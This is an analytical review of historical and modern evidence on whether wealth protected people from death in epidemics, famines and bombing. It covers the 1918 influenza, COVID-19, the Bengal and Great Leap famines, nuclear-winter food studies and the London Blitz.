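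Mortality was higher where there were more people per room, but the effect was not statistically significant. People with a bathroom had significantly lower mortality, but nearly all the bathrooms were in Frogner, so this may only reflect the difference between Frogner and Grønland-Wexels. People in Grønland-Wexels died at a 60% higher rate than people of the same class in Frogner. Within Frogner, mortality did not differ significantly by class, even though about a third of the residents were workers, many of them maids who lived in their employers' homes. The maids may have benefited from those homes, but 81 deaths are too few to rule out a moderate gap in mortality between them and their employers.

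In Sweden the pattern looks more like exposure at work. *Social Class and Excess Mortality in Sweden During the 1918 Influenza Pandemic* (Bengtsson, Dribe and Eriksson, 2018) combined the 1910 census with death records for everyone aged 30 to 59. Between July 1918 and June 1919, mortality was about 80% above normal for men and 70% for women. Among men, farmers had the smallest increase. Low-skilled workers, such as loggers, painters and fishermen, had the largest, ahead of unskilled labourers. White-collar men did slightly better than skilled craftsmen, but the difference could be due to chance. The gaps between classes were narrower among women, but the two lowest classes again had the largest increases.

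Bengtsson and colleagues conclude that income and living standards can't be the main explanation, because mortality would then have fallen steadily from the bottom class to the top. Many farmers worked on their own land and met few people, which would explain their low mortality, although the study doesn't test this. The study has other limits. The occupations were recorded eight years before 1918, the researchers could link only about 70% of deaths to the census, and the farmer category included everyone from smallholders to great landowners.

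If wealth protects people partly by keeping them apart from others, the advantage should shrink when everyone has to live together. Two studies in the review by Mamelund and colleagues fit this idea. On the *Tahiti*, a New Zealand troopship, 77 of about 1,200 people died in 1918, and the men's occupations before they enlisted made no significant difference to their risk of dying. A larger study of New Zealand's soldiers, based on 930 deaths, found no significant difference either. But armies selected men for fitness, so the poorer soldiers were probably healthier than poor civilians.

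In 2020, many well-paid people could avoid contact with others much more than anyone in Kristiania could. Burlina and Rodríguez-Pose (2023), in *Inequality, poverty, deprivation and the uneven spread of COVID-19 in Europe*, describe the main ways. Office staff could work from home and avoid public transport. Larger homes gave people space to isolate from a sick relative, and those with second homes in the countryside or by the sea could leave the city during lockdowns, as rich Londoners had done during plagues. Many low-paid workers had to keep meeting people face to face. Wealth therefore probably reduced exposure, but the paper's statistics don't include remote work or second homes, so they don't measure the benefit.

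Wealth also brought some people into contact with the virus early. Decoster and colleagues report that Belgium's outbreak is mostly attributed to skiers who returned from Italy and Austria around the start of March 2020. Burlina and Rodríguez-Pose found a similar pattern across 228 European regions. They measured the share of each region's people in the top fifth of European incomes, and adjusted for factors such as pollution, transport links and the age of the population. Where that share was ten percentage points higher, excess mortality was about 7 points higher in the first half of 2020, 4 points higher in the second half and 2 points higher in the first half of 2021. The first wave hit Madrid, Milan, London and Paris hard, and all four are rich and well connected.

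These comparisons of places suggest that living in a rich city could cancel out some of the benefit of being rich, though they don't show that rich Parisians died more often than poor ones. Swedish registers give an idea of the size of this effect. *A population-based cohort study of socio-demographic risk factors for COVID-19 deaths* (Drefahl, Wallace and colleagues, 2020) covered nearly eight million adults up to 7 May 2020. Men in the lowest third of incomes died of COVID-19 at 1.76 times the rate of men in the top third, but men in Stockholm county died at 4.5 times the rate of men elsewhere. By those figures, a man in the top third in Stockholm county was about two and a half times as likely to die of COVID-19 as a man in the bottom third elsewhere in Sweden.

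### Falling ill

In 1918, class seems to have had less effect on who caught influenza than on who died of it. Mamelund describes surveys from the time in several American cities and in Bergen, Norway, in which income or occupation was only weakly related to falling ill but more strongly related to dying once ill. A similar survey of four English cities found no clear relationship with either illness or death. In the American survey in Mamelund and colleagues' review, 26,824 of 94,678 people reported influenza, pneumonia or a doubtful case. When more than a quarter of the population falls ill within a few months, it's hard for anyone with an ordinary social life to avoid infection.

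The Bergen data also show that the class pattern changed during the pandemic. *1918 pandemic morbidity* measured status by apartment size and compared reported illness among 10,633 people across three waves. The poor were more likely to fall ill in the summer of 1918 and the rich that autumn, with no difference in the winter of 1919. The likely reason is that the poor had been more exposed in the summer, so more of them had some immunity by autumn.

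This matters because the summer wave was relatively mild. Suppose, for illustration, that influenza killed 0.5% of those who caught it in summer and 2% of those who caught it in autumn. If 30% of the poor fell ill in summer and 20% in autumn, 0.55% of them would die. If 15% of the rich fell ill in summer and 30% in autumn, about 0.68% of them would die, even though fewer of them fell ill overall. The Bergen survey didn't count deaths, so we can't tell from it whether this happened. But it does show that avoiding infection for a few months isn't necessarily an advantage, unless people can keep avoiding it until the danger has passed or a vaccine arrives.

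Counts of illness can also mislead, because richer people may be more likely to see a doctor. In 2009 a study in western Iran found more confirmed swine flu among better-educated patients. In Massachusetts, hospital patients from the richest areas were more likely to enter intensive care than those from less affluent ones. Mamelund and colleagues say social differences in testing and demand for treatment might explain the Massachusetts result.

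### London's wealthy districts, 1890–92

Uneven diagnosis may also explain the most striking exception to the usual gradient. The Russian flu pandemic, which some researchers now think was caused by a coronavirus, reached London in late December 1889. *The contrary Russian flu* (Peterson, 2026) compared recorded influenza deaths per person in the city's sanitary districts with the share of households that had live-in servants. In all three waves, richer districts tended to record more deaths per person. More crowded districts tended to record fewer, though only weakly.

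| Year | Recorded influenza deaths | Estimated total | Share recorded | Correlation with district wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1890 | 644 | 2,800 | 23% | 0.57 |
| 1891 | 2,318 | 5,800 | 40% | 0.35 |
| 1892 | 2,216 | 8,000 | 28% | 0.37 |

The estimated totals come from F. A. Dixey, who in 1892 added the excess deaths from other respiratory diseases, such as bronchitis and pneumonia. Doctors had no test for influenza and evidently missed most of the deaths it caused. Peterson points out that this would not affect the correlations if doctors missed the same proportion everywhere, but acknowledges that the equal proportion is an assumption. That assumption is doubtful. Suppose influenza killed 3 people per thousand in a rich district and 4.5 in a poor one. If doctors recognised half of the deaths in the rich district and a quarter in the poor one, the records would show 1.5 and 1.1 per thousand,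 and the rich district would look more dangerous.

The table partly supports this explanation. The correlation with wealth was strongest in 1890, when doctors recorded the smallest share of the deaths, and weakest in 1891, when they recorded the largest. We'd expect this if the doctors of rich patients were quicker to recognise an unfamiliar disease, though three waves are too few to establish a pattern. Henry Parsons, the physician who wrote the official reports on the epidemic, also noticed high influenza mortality in well-to-do areas in 1892, but he presumably relied on the same kind of death records, so his observation isn't independent confirmation. Dixey's totals would be a better test, but they aren't broken down by district.

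Peterson's death rates also aren't adjusted for age. If influenza killed 10 per thousand people over 60 and 1 per thousand younger people, a district with 10% of its population over 60 would have a death rate of 1.9 per thousand, and a district with 6% would have 1.5, even though people of the same age faced the same risk. Rich districts may have had more old people, because their residents lived longer. They also had many young servants, which would lower their death rates. Without ages for each district, we can't tell which effect was larger.

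Finally, the wealth measure is a count of households with servants, so the districts that score as rich had many working-class people living in their employers' homes. Some of the dead in those districts were probably maids and cooks. The London figures are therefore weak evidence that rich people were more likely to die of the Russian flu. They are still a reason for caution, because they show no sign of the protection rich districts had in the plague of 1665.

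### Dying once ill

Poor health probably explains much of why infection was more dangerous for the poor in 1918. Most deaths in Kristiania followed pneumonia or another complication. According to Mamelund, hunger weakens people's resistance to the bacterial infections that often follow influenza, though it doesn't make them more likely to catch the virus itself. In 1920, 2.9% of schoolchildren in Frogner were underweight, against 16.3% in Wexels, and across the city's parishes the correlation between the proportion of underweight children and influenza mortality was 0.68. Tuberculosis, which made influenza more dangerous, killed 2.9 people per thousand in Grønland during the war and 0.8 in Frogner.

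Skeletons from Cleveland, Ohio, also suggest that the pandemic did not kill the healthy and the frail alike. Amanda Wissler and Sharon DeWitte examined the shin bones of 369 people for *Frailty and survival in the 1918 influenza pandemic* (2023). Infection, injury or poor nutrition can cause new bone to form on the shin. During the pandemic, people whose lesions were still active had more than twice the hazard of death of the comparison group. Like the plague skeletons, the bones are evidence of frailty, not wealth, and the collection consists largely of unclaimed bodies, mostly of poor people. The study therefore doesn't compare classes, though it helps explain why a healthier class would survive more often.

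*Inequitable impact of infection* (Gustafsson, San Sebastian and colleagues, 2021) separates the risk of dying once ill with COVID-19 from the risk of catching it. The study followed 72,728 people in Sweden aged 26 or older who had tested positive during the first wave, of whom 5,863 died. After adjustment for age, sex, earlier illness and household circumstances, the poorest fifth died at 1.62 times the rate of the richest fifth (or, comparing the richest with the poorest, 0.62 times). Education made much less difference, with those with the least schooling dying at 1.11 times the rate of those with the most.

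Adjusting for earlier illness hardly changed the gap by income. Gustafsson and colleagues suggest that unequal care may partly explain the gap. But the poorest fifth were also about 1.5 times as likely as the richest to be admitted to hospital and to intensive care, so hospitals don't seem to have been turning them away. Poorer patients may have sought help later, or had illnesses that no specialist had recorded. Testing could also have exaggerated the gap. If poorer people with mild symptoms were less likely to get a test, the poor patients in the study would have been sicker on average than the rich ones.

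Among patients already in hospital, the class gap is hard to find. Mamelund and colleagues found no clear difference by social status in the few influenza studies that compared patients who entered intensive care or died with other hospital patients. In New Mexico in 2009, people from poorer counties were more likely to be hospitalized with swine flu, but county income did not predict which of the 926 hospitalized patients needed a ventilator or died. Only 35 of them died, however. Hospital patients are also a selected group, because most people with mild illness are never admitted.

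Belgium's nursing homes provide a larger example of people in similar conditions. Decoster and colleagues estimate that COVID-19 killed 3.6% of all residents between March and May 2020. Mortality rose by about the same amount in every income group, and there had been no clear income gradient before the pandemic either. Nearly all residents were already frail when they moved in, and they shared buildings and staff, so money that might have protected them at home seems to have made no difference.

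### Treatment and vaccines

Medical care gave the rich little advantage in 1918. There was no effective vaccine or antiviral drug, and hospital patients don't seem to have survived more often than those nursed at home by their families. But the rich could more easily afford to rest. Health officials in Kristiania advised people to go to bed as soon as they had symptoms and stay there until the fever had gone. Mamelund suggests that workers without savings or sickness insurance were less able to follow this advice, and so more likely to develop pneumonia. Officials also printed the advice in newspapers and on posters, which may have reached fewer of the less educated.

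The first COVID-19 vaccines became available to the public in December 2020, so avoiding infection until then was much more valuable than it had been in Bergen, where people who escaped the summer wave had no protection against the autumn wave. The main advantage in getting vaccinated early was living in a country that had bought doses. European governments generally gave the vaccine free and in an order based mainly on age, medical risk and occupation, so a rich person couldn't easily buy an earlier place. Sweden gave some priority to socially vulnerable people.

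Results from Finland fit the idea that education became more of an advantage later in the pandemic. *Inequality in life expectancy losses by education in Finland during COVID-19 pandemic* (2026) compared actual mortality with a forecast of mortality without the pandemic. In 2020, men lost 0.36 years of life expectancy if they had higher education, 0.40 if they had an intermediate education, and only 0.2 if they were in the least educated group. Women's life expectancy hardly changed. The pattern reversed between 2021 and 2023, and the largest losses were among the least educated men and women in 2022.

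Vaccination may have contributed to the reversal, but far more people also caught the virus after 2020, and the losses in 2020 were small enough that an error in the forecast could matter. Excess mortality across Europe also shifted towards poorer regions during 2020, when almost nobody had been vaccinated. Burlina and Rodríguez-Pose found that regions with higher output per person had more excess deaths in the first half of that year and fewer in the second.

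### COVID-19 deaths by income

The Belgian registers show the combined effect of all these steps. In the spring of 2020, excess deaths among men over 65 outside nursing homes were about two and a half times as common in the poorest tenth as in the richest. For women the figures were 269 and 96 per 100,000, a ratio of 2.8. The gap is smaller when the richest tenth is compared with everyone else. If excess deaths fell evenly from each tenth to the next, as the paper's straight-line estimate assumes, the richest tenth had a risk ratio of about 0.55 for men and 0.50 for women compared with the other nine-tenths.

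Most of that advantage existed before the pandemic. Among older women, total mortality in the poorest tenth was 2.1 times that in the richest tenth before the pandemic and 2.3 times during it. The ratio rose even less among older men. Decoster and colleagues found no significant excess mortality in any income group under the age of 65. Van den Borre et al. (2024) studied three waves in Belgium and found that the usual inequalities by income and education persisted among the elderly, while the gap by education widened among the middle-aged.

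In Sweden the gap was much wider among people of working age than among the old. Drefahl and colleagues found that among people aged 20 to 65, the poorest third by income died of COVID-19 at 5.4 times the rate of the richest third, with a confidence interval from 3.5 to 8.4. Part of this gap may be reverse causation, because illness can lower income. COVID-19 killed 30 of the 3.8 million Swedes aged 20 to 49 in the first eight weeks, or about eight per million, so a poor 40-year-old was almost certain to survive even if their risk was several times that of a rich one.

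A 2020 study of France by Brandily and colleagues, which Decoster and colleagues summarise, found that excess mortality in the poorest municipalities was twice as high as in the others. That is close to the Belgian result for individuals, but the French study compares places, so the difference may partly reflect where the virus had spread, as the extra risk in Belgium's poor municipalities did.

### Diseases that kill more of the infected

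All these figures come from diseases that most people survived. *The Spanish flu in Uppsala* puts Sweden's influenza deaths between July 1918 and June 1919 at 5.9 per thousand people and the share of Swedes infected at 20% to 60%. Dividing deaths by infections gives a fatality rate of about 1% to 3%. A disease that spread as widely but killed a third of those infected would kill between 7% and 20% of the population.

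A ratio of 0.55 or 0.7 wouldn't necessarily hold for a disease that kills a third of the people it infects. The advantage of good health might shrink, since such a disease must kill many people who were healthy beforehand, and plague skeletons suggest that the Black Death killed the frail less selectively than ordinary causes of death do. Medical care would help less if hospitals were full or their staff were ill or afraid to come in. Avoiding infection would matter far more, and rich people would have stronger reasons to use their space and savings to do it. But in 2020, people who stayed at home depended on others to deliver food, keep the power on and collect the rubbish. Those workers faced a disease that was unlikely to kill them, and it's unclear how many would have kept working if it had killed one in three people who caught it.

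## Famine: who can still obtain food

Some food nearly always remains during a famine. In *Poverty and Famines*, the economist Amartya Sen (1981) argued that the people who starve are those who cannot lawfully obtain enough of it. He used the term "entitlement" for the food a person can lawfully grow, buy, earn or receive from others. In the Bengal famine of 1943, people with no legal claim to the food died in front of well-stocked shops that the state was protecting.

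For someone who lives by selling one thing, such as labour or fish, Sen gives a simple formula:

most food obtainable = amount sold × its price ÷ price of food

Three hypothetical families each need 10 kg of rice a week, in a district where rice costs 1 rupee per kilogram. A farm labourer earns 15 rupees a week and a government official earns 90. A landowner harvests the equivalent of 40 kg a week, keeps 10 and sells 30. If the price of rice triples while wages stay the same, the labourer can buy only 5 kg, half of what the family needs. The official can still buy the full 10 kg, though it now takes a third of the family's income instead of a ninth. The landowner still keeps 10 kg and now earns 90 rupees from the surplus instead of 30.

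The labourer and the official have lost the same proportion of their buying power, but only the labourer had little to spare. A family that buys its food can survive until the price reaches a certain multiple of its original level. That multiple is the family's original entitlement divided by its needs, which is 1.5 for the labourer and 9 for the official.

Prices in parts of Bengal exceeded both limits. Rice cost about 7 rupees a maund (37 kg) in Calcutta in December 1941 and 37 rupees by August 1943. One report from Dacca that autumn gave a price of 105 rupees, about 15 times the Calcutta price of 1941. Farm records from Birbhum, a district in western Bengal, show that the daily wage for unskilled work rose by a third between December 1941 and May 1943, but the amount of rice it bought fell from about 2.5 kg to 0.6 kg. Barbers did even worse, because people who are short of food put off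 haircuts. By that May, the price of a haircut bought less than a fifth as much rice as before.

### Who became destitute in Bengal

The Bengal famine followed a cyclone, a poor winter harvest and the Japanese conquest of Burma, which had supplied some of Bengal's rice. Military spending also pushed up prices. The government considered Calcutta's industries essential to the war, so it helped employers guarantee food to more than a million workers and their dependants. To supply the city, officials bought rice in the countryside at market prices, which raised the price for everyone there. As a result, a clerk in a Calcutta firm had guaranteed food when many richer people in the villages did not.

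The best evidence on occupations comes from a survey by P. C. Mahalanobis, R. Mukherjea and A. Ghosh in 1944–45. They chose 386 villages, mostly where the famine had been severe, and sampled a fifth of the families in each, nearly 16,000 in all. They recorded each family's occupation in January 1939, January 1943 and May 1944. Sen used their data to calculate how many families in each occupation became destitute.

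| Occupation | Became destitute, 1939–43 | Became destitute, 1943–44 | Rise in monthly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peasants and sharecroppers | 0.7% | 1.3% | 5.6 times |
| Landowners who did not farm | 0.7% | 1.6% | 6.9 times |
| Professions and services | 1.4% | 2.1% | 4.5 times |
| Trade | 1.1% | 2.2% | 6 times |
| Crafts | 3.0% | 3.8% | 3.8 times |
| Farm labourers | 1.7% | 4.6% | 8.1 times |
| Fishing | 1.6% | 9.6% | 18 times |

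The last column adjusts for the different lengths of the two periods (48 and 16 months). It's approximate because the percentages are small and rounded.

Landowners who did not farm had about a third of the labourers' risk of destitution during the famine, and professional families a little under half. Peasants did slightly better than either, even though many were poor, because they grew rice and needed to buy less of it. Fishing families suffered most, partly because officials, on military advice, had requisitioned and destroyed boats that the Japanese might have used.

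These figures don't count deaths, and the survey began after the worst of the famine, so it missed families in which everyone had died. A smaller survey of five villages in Faridpur, in eastern Bengal, comes closer to measuring mortality. It found that 40% of farm labourers' families had been "wiped off" during 1943, compared with 6% of peasants' and sharecroppers' families. Landlords and office employees suffered less destitution than either group. However, five badly hit villages cannot represent Bengal, and some of the "wiped off" families may have left rather than died.

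### Was there enough rice?

Sen's most disputed claim is that Bengal had no exceptional shortage of food. By his figures, the supply of rice in 1943 was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years and 13% above that of 1941, when there was no famine. He blamed rising demand, and farmers and traders who held rice back hoping for higher prices.

Ó Gráda (2007), in *The Ripple that Drowns?*, argues that rice really was scarce. Official estimates put the winter crop of 1942–43 about a third below the previous year's, and the chairman of the official inquiry later called the data behind its calculations "quite unreliable". A campaign against hoarding, which had 30,000 full-time workers at its height, found only 100,000 tons in large private stores, little more than 1% of Sen's estimate of a year's supply. Rice prices also stayed fairly high in early 1944, when hoarders should have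 been selling their stocks.

The disagreement matters because the two explanations imply different victims. If rice is plentiful but its price has risen, growers should gain, whereas if the harvest has failed, they lose too. Ó Gráda points out that about 8% of families who lived by farming, or by farming and labouring, moved to a lower-status occupation between January 1943 and May 1944. Bengal also recorded 2.7 million sales of whole or part holdings after the famine. In a survey of destitute migrants in Calcutta, over a fifth of the families had farmed as owners or tenants.

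This is good evidence that owning some land was not enough, but it doesn't show that farmers fared as badly as labourers. Only 3.5% of farm labourers' families moved down in status, but they were already near the bottom. The average holding was too small to feed a family, so many landholders had to buy rice for part of the year. Sen notes that some peasants sold too much after the harvest and later had to buy rice back at a much higher price.

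On either account, people with large holdings or secure salaries were much safer than the landless. Only 3% of landowners who did not farm and 1.5% of professional families moved down in status. Some people evidently had money to spare, since they bought the land that others sold in distress. *Professor Sen's explanations examined*, a critique of the entitlement account, cites the survey's estimate that 1.6 million of Bengal's 10.2 million rural families sold or mortgaged land. Many of these families had been in trouble for years. Paul (2024), in *1930-1943*, found that the famine tended to be more severe in areas where more people had sold land in distress during the 1930s.

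### Matlab, Bangladesh, 1974–75

Bangladesh offers better evidence on deaths. A famine that began there in 1974, after unusually destructive floods, killed around 1.5 million people, or about 2% of the population, according to *Theorising the politics of famine* (Hossain, 2025). Medical researchers were already registering every birth, death and move in Matlab, a rural area with about a quarter of a million people. *Sociodemographic differentials in mortality during the 1974–75 famine in a rural area* (Razzaque, 1989) combined these records with a 1974 census and used ownership of certain household goods as a measure of wealth.

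Mortality rose by 117% among the poor and 28% among the rich, compared with the period without famine. The increase was significant at every age except 5 to 14 among the poor, but only at 65 and over among the rich.

These percentages show how much the famine widened the gap, whatever its size beforehand. The death rate rose by a factor of 1.28 among the rich and 2.17 among the poor, so the ratio of the rich group's rate to the poor group's fell by about 41%. If that ratio had been 0.8 before the famine, it would have been about 0.47 during it. The famine made survival in Matlab much more unequal, whereas COVID-19 barely changed the ratio among older Belgians.

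Some of the difference could be reverse causation, because the census took place in the year the famine began and families already in trouble might have sold their goods before they were counted. Household goods are also only a rough guide to land, which matters more to a family's food supply. But a survey by Colin McCord and colleagues in Companiganj, another rural part of Bangladesh, found that in 1975 people in landless families died at roughly three times the rate of those in families with three acres or more.

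"Rich" here means rich for a village in one of the world's poorest countries. Most of these families would have seemed very poor to a Calcutta merchant, but their small advantages prevented a large rise in deaths among them.

### When the state distributes food

Money matters less when a government decides who gets food. Hossain describes a theory that rulers may let people starve if they don't depend on those people's support. Authoritarian governments are more likely than democracies to give food aid to important supporters instead of the hungriest people.

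In Leningrad, which German and Finnish forces besieged from September 1941, the city authorities divided residents into ration classes. When rations were lowest, from 20 November to 25 December, manual workers received 250 g of bread a day, and office staff, adult dependants and children received 125 g. The bread contained cellulose and other fillers, and neither ration could keep a person alive for long. Historians commonly estimate that about 800,000 civilians died in the siege, mostly of hunger. A professor's widow without a job received the same ration as any other dependant, but she could trade jewellery for bread on the illegal market until she had none left.

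Senior Communist Party officials ate outside this system. In March 1942 one of them, Nikolai Ribkovsky, wrote in his diary about a party rest home that served meat every day, as well as caviar and wine. Access to food at work could matter more than rank. The historian Richard Bidlack found that none of the 713 people employed at the Krupskaya sweet factory at the start of 1942 starved to death.

China's Great Leap famine shows this on a much larger scale. In 1958 the government forced peasants into communes, and over the next two years the harvest fell sharply. Estimates of deaths between 1959 and 1961 range from about 15 million to more than 30 million. The state took grain from the villages to feed the cities. Ó Gráda gives the annual changes in grain supplies, which can be converted into an index with 1957 as 100.

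| Year | Grain harvest | Grain left in the countryside | Grain allotted to cities | National deaths per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 103 | 98 | 123 | 12.0 |
| 1959 | 87 | 76 | 140 | 14.6 |
| 1960 | 74 | 70 | 91 | 25.4 |
| 1961 | 76 | 76 | 76 | 14.2 |

In 1959 the harvest was 13% smaller than in 1957, but the cities received 40% more grain. Some of the extra grain fed new urban workers, so the amount per person rose by less. By 1961 the grain supply had fallen by as large a share since 1957 in the cities as in the villages. The cities' advantage came mainly in the first two years, when it mattered most.

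Official figures show that between 1957 and 1960 the death rate rose from 8.5 to 13.8 per thousand in urban areas and from 11.1 to 28.6 in rural ones. The ratio of the urban rate to the rural rate therefore fell from 0.77 to 0.48, a change similar to the one in Matlab. Both 1960 rates are probably too low because many deaths went unrecorded, but counting the missing rural deaths would widen the gap.

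Rank also mattered within the cities. In 1960 the government introduced extra rations for officials according to their grade. The journalist Yang Jisheng records in *Tombstone*, his history of the famine, that senior officials received meat and eggs, and those below them sugar and soybeans. Ó Gráda compared 23 provinces and found that, at a given level of income and harvest loss, the rise in mortality was about 17% smaller where an extra 1% of the population belonged to the Communist Party. He suggests that areas loyal to the leadership may have received more help. Because this result compares provinces rather than individuals, it doesn't show that party members themselves survived more often.

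Government officials in Henan province could still hold a banquet during the famine of 1943. The American journalist Theodore White had been reporting there on people who ate elm bark and parents who sold their children. Before he left the provincial capital, the officials served him and a colleague chicken, beef, fish and three iced cakes.

### Famine fevers

Having enough to eat did not protect anyone completely, because most people who died in famines before the twentieth century died of infectious diseases. Hungry people left home to look for work or food, crowded together in towns and relief camps, and spread infections to people who were not hungry.

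In Bengal, deaths peaked in December 1943, when starvation was already declining and farmers were harvesting a record rice crop. Malaria, cholera and smallpox had spread through a weakened population. Dyson, in *Demographic Responses to Famines in South Asia*, estimates from registration records that the famine killed about 1.8 to 2.1 million people, fewer than the 3 million Sen had calculated. He found a similar delay in the Central Provinces of India, where the rains failed in 1896 and again in 1899. Food prices rose at once, but mortality stayed relatively low for several months. It peaked about a year after prices first rose, when the rains returned and brought malaria.

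Hunger on its own sometimes caused few deaths. In 1905–06, parts of western India produced only about a quarter of their normal harvest, yet the death rate in the Bombay Presidency was lower than in the previous four years. Dry weather may have reduced plague by killing rat fleas, and the government provided relief early. Without an epidemic, such a famine posed little danger to the rich or to many of the poor.

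In the Irish famine of the 1840s, well-fed people were also at risk if they had contact with the sick. Lice spread typhus and relapsing fever through workhouses, soup kitchens and crowded cabins. The Board of Health appointed 473 doctors to special fever duty, and 36 of them died, about one in 13. Dozens of clergymen also died of fever in 1847, many after visiting the sick. Doctors at the time noticed that well-off people caught typhus less often than the poor but were more likely to die once infected. This may be partly because many of the poor had survived typhus in childhood, when it is milder, and become immune.

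The famine killed about 120 of every thousand people in Ireland. The fever doctors' death rate was about 76 per thousand, even though they had enough food and were nearly all of working age, when the risk of death is normally low. Having food gave them only limited protection because they could not avoid the sick, whereas a landlord who spent the famine in London avoided both hunger and contact with the sick.

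Kelly and Ó Gráda (2010), in *Living Standards and Mortality since the Middle Ages*, found signs that famine disease also reached the top of English society. To track deaths among poor tenants in the decades before the Black Death, they counted 12,378 inheritances on 77 manors belonging to the bishops of Winchester. For nobles in the same period, they used 1,819 of the official inquiries into dead landholders' estates that Russell used to study the plague.

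A 10% fall in labourers' real wages raised tenants' deaths by about 5% in the same year and another 5% in the next. Such a fall usually meant that a bad harvest had made grain more expensive. Nobles' deaths rose by about 5% in the same year, which could be due to chance, and by about 9% in the next. Few nobles can have been short of bread, so this larger, later rise suggests an epidemic that began among hungry people and took time to spread to the nobility.

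Even the 9% figure is very uncertain, because an average of fewer than 40 nobles died each year. The true increase could be anywhere from about 2% to 17%. In 1317, however, at the height of the worst famine of the period, tenants' deaths rose steeply but nobles' did not. Kelly and Ó Gráda suspect that officials failed to record some noble deaths under a weak king, but wealth may also have protected the nobles that year.

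The records don't give death rates, but they show that bad harvests increased deaths among nobles and tenants in similar proportions, so the nobles' risk of dying relative to the tenants' probably changed little. Nobles could still have been much less likely to die than tenants in both good and bad years.

In Matlab, by contrast, the ratio fell by two-fifths. Bangladesh had relatively little malaria by the 1970s, and modern medicine could treat or prevent many of the infections that had killed the rich in earlier famines. Ó Gráda notes that in wartime Leningrad, Greece and the western Netherlands, most victims died of starvation rather than disease. In popular accounts of the Great Leap famine, most victims also starved. When sanitation and vaccination control epidemics, food protects people more completely, and the gap in survival between those who have it and those who don't is likely to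 be larger.

Relief for the poor can also protect the rich. Kelly and Ó Gráda found that the link between low wages and deaths in England had almost disappeared by the late seventeenth century, even though real wages had fallen by about a third since the late sixteenth. By then parishes were taxing their residents to support the poor, who no longer had to wander in search of food.

### When food is short everywhere

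In each of these famines, there was food elsewhere. In the winter of 1942–43, rice cost about 14 rupees a maund in Bengal and between 6 and 9 rupees in three neighbouring provinces, but the authorities had banned exports between provinces. The Indian government asked the British government for ships to import 600,000 tons of wheat, but the British agreed to only a small part of the request. Bengal's next big harvest arrived within a year, and until then a rich family could pay a smuggler or move to a place with more food.

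A worldwide shortage would be different. The most detailed studies of such a shortage are about nuclear war, in which smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and cool the planet for years. *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production* (Lili Xia and colleagues, 2022) uses climate models to estimate the effects of 5 to 150 million tonnes of soot, then calculates how much food each country could still produce.

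The world's crops provided about 7% fewer calories over the first five years in the mildest case, and about 90% fewer by the third or fourth year in the most severe, a war between the United States and Russia. Xia and colleagues estimate that more than 2 billion people could starve after a large war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion, over three-quarters of the people in the model, after the war between the United States and Russia.

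Those estimates are much less certain than the historical figures. Researchers disagree about how much soot a nuclear war would send into the upper atmosphere, and a group at Los Alamos National Laboratory found much less for a regional war than earlier studies had. Xia and colleagues also assume that international trade stops, and that each country gives a survival ration to as many people as it can and nothing to the rest. They estimate how many people could eat under those conditions, but don't predict which people would get the food.

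Even in the worst case, enough food would remain in many countries for a small elite. In a country that could feed a tenth of its people, the richest 1% would need only a tenth of the remaining food. Almost none of them would starve if they got it, but 90% would starve if the government chose the survivors by lottery. Their survival would therefore depend on how the food was distributed as well as on the size of the harvest.

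If markets kept working, a person's rank in wealth would matter more than the amount they owned. In a town of 100 families with food for 10 and no way to import more, the price would rise until only 10 families could pay it. The eleventh-richest family would starve even if it owned several houses, and doubling everyone's money would not save it. Extra money could bring rice into Bengal from elsewhere, but in a worldwide shortage, people who spent more would mostly be taking food from someone else.

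But there are strong reasons to doubt that markets would keep working. The landowner in the first example sold surplus rice because the money could buy other things. If money bought very little, or if another bad harvest was coming, keeping the rice would be safer. Governments would probably seize and ration food, as they did in Leningrad and China, and favour soldiers, officials and workers they needed. A rich person with no useful position might then do no better than an ordinary dependant, unless they had their own store of food. Sen's account deliberately leaves out looting because it covers only lawful ways of obtaining food. This simplification is reasonable for Bengal, where the police protected the shops, but less so for a country where the police were starving too and hungry people might attack anyone with food.

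After the most severe war, harvests could stay far below normal for most of a decade, so a family would need to keep its access to food through several bad years. Where the family lived could matter more than its wealth. In Xia and colleagues' worst case, Australia and New Zealand can still feed their own people, while the United States, Russia and most of Europe lose nearly all their crops. A wealthy American could move to Australia or New Zealand only if planes or ships were still running and those countries let them in.

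Later studies have looked at how much farmers could adapt. Yuning Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes*, modelled maize at more than 38,000 places and found that world production fell by 7% in the mildest case and about 80% in the most severe. Switching to faster-ripening varieties raised output by about 10% compared with making no change, far too little to make up for a loss as large as the most severe one. Morgan Rivers and colleagues (2024), in *Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could mitigate global famine*, are more optimistic. They consider a wider range of responses, such as feeding people crops that would otherwise go to animals, growing seaweed, and keeping trade going between countries. Continued trade would let people in the worst-hit countries buy food from places that still had some to sell.

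## Bombing: where people live and what shelter they have

Wealth helps people survive bombing only through decisions made before a raid about where to live, what kind of building and shelter to have, and whether to leave. An air raid is over in hours, whereas a family in a famine can keep buying food until its money runs out. The most detailed records are for the County of London, roughly today's inner London. Air raids killed 17,811 people there between 1939 and 1944, according to London County Council (1944). About 70% of them died in 1940 and 1941, mostly during the Blitz, the German bombing campaign of September 1940 to May 1941.

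### Why bombs fell on poor districts

The historian Richard Overy writes in *The Dangers of the Blitz Spirit* (2013) that the German air force aimed mainly at docks and their warehouses, aircraft factories in the Midlands, and London's administrative and financial centre. Dockworkers lived close to the docks in crowded, badly built houses, and in Birmingham and Coventry cheap housing stood next to the factories. At night, even well-trained crews inevitably hit the surrounding streets.

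The first major raid on London, on 7 September 1940, followed this pattern. At the Surrey Commercial Docks in Bermondsey, about 3,000 people lived beside half a million tons of timber. The timber caught fire, and residents had to escape along a single road with high flames on both sides (Bryant, *London Blitz*, 2021).

When London was bombed, wealth made a house safer mainly by letting its owner live in a different part of the city. *Neighborhood Effects*, an economic study of the wartime destruction, compares pre-war property values with later damage in the 8,720 small areas of the County of London that had housing in 1936. It estimates that pre-war property values were about 38% lower in areas where every building was seriously damaged than in areas with no serious damage. But among areas within the same hexagon, about 1 km across, the difference was only about 2% and could easily be due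 to chance. So an expensive house in a heavily bombed neighbourhood was about as likely to be hit as the cheap houses around it.

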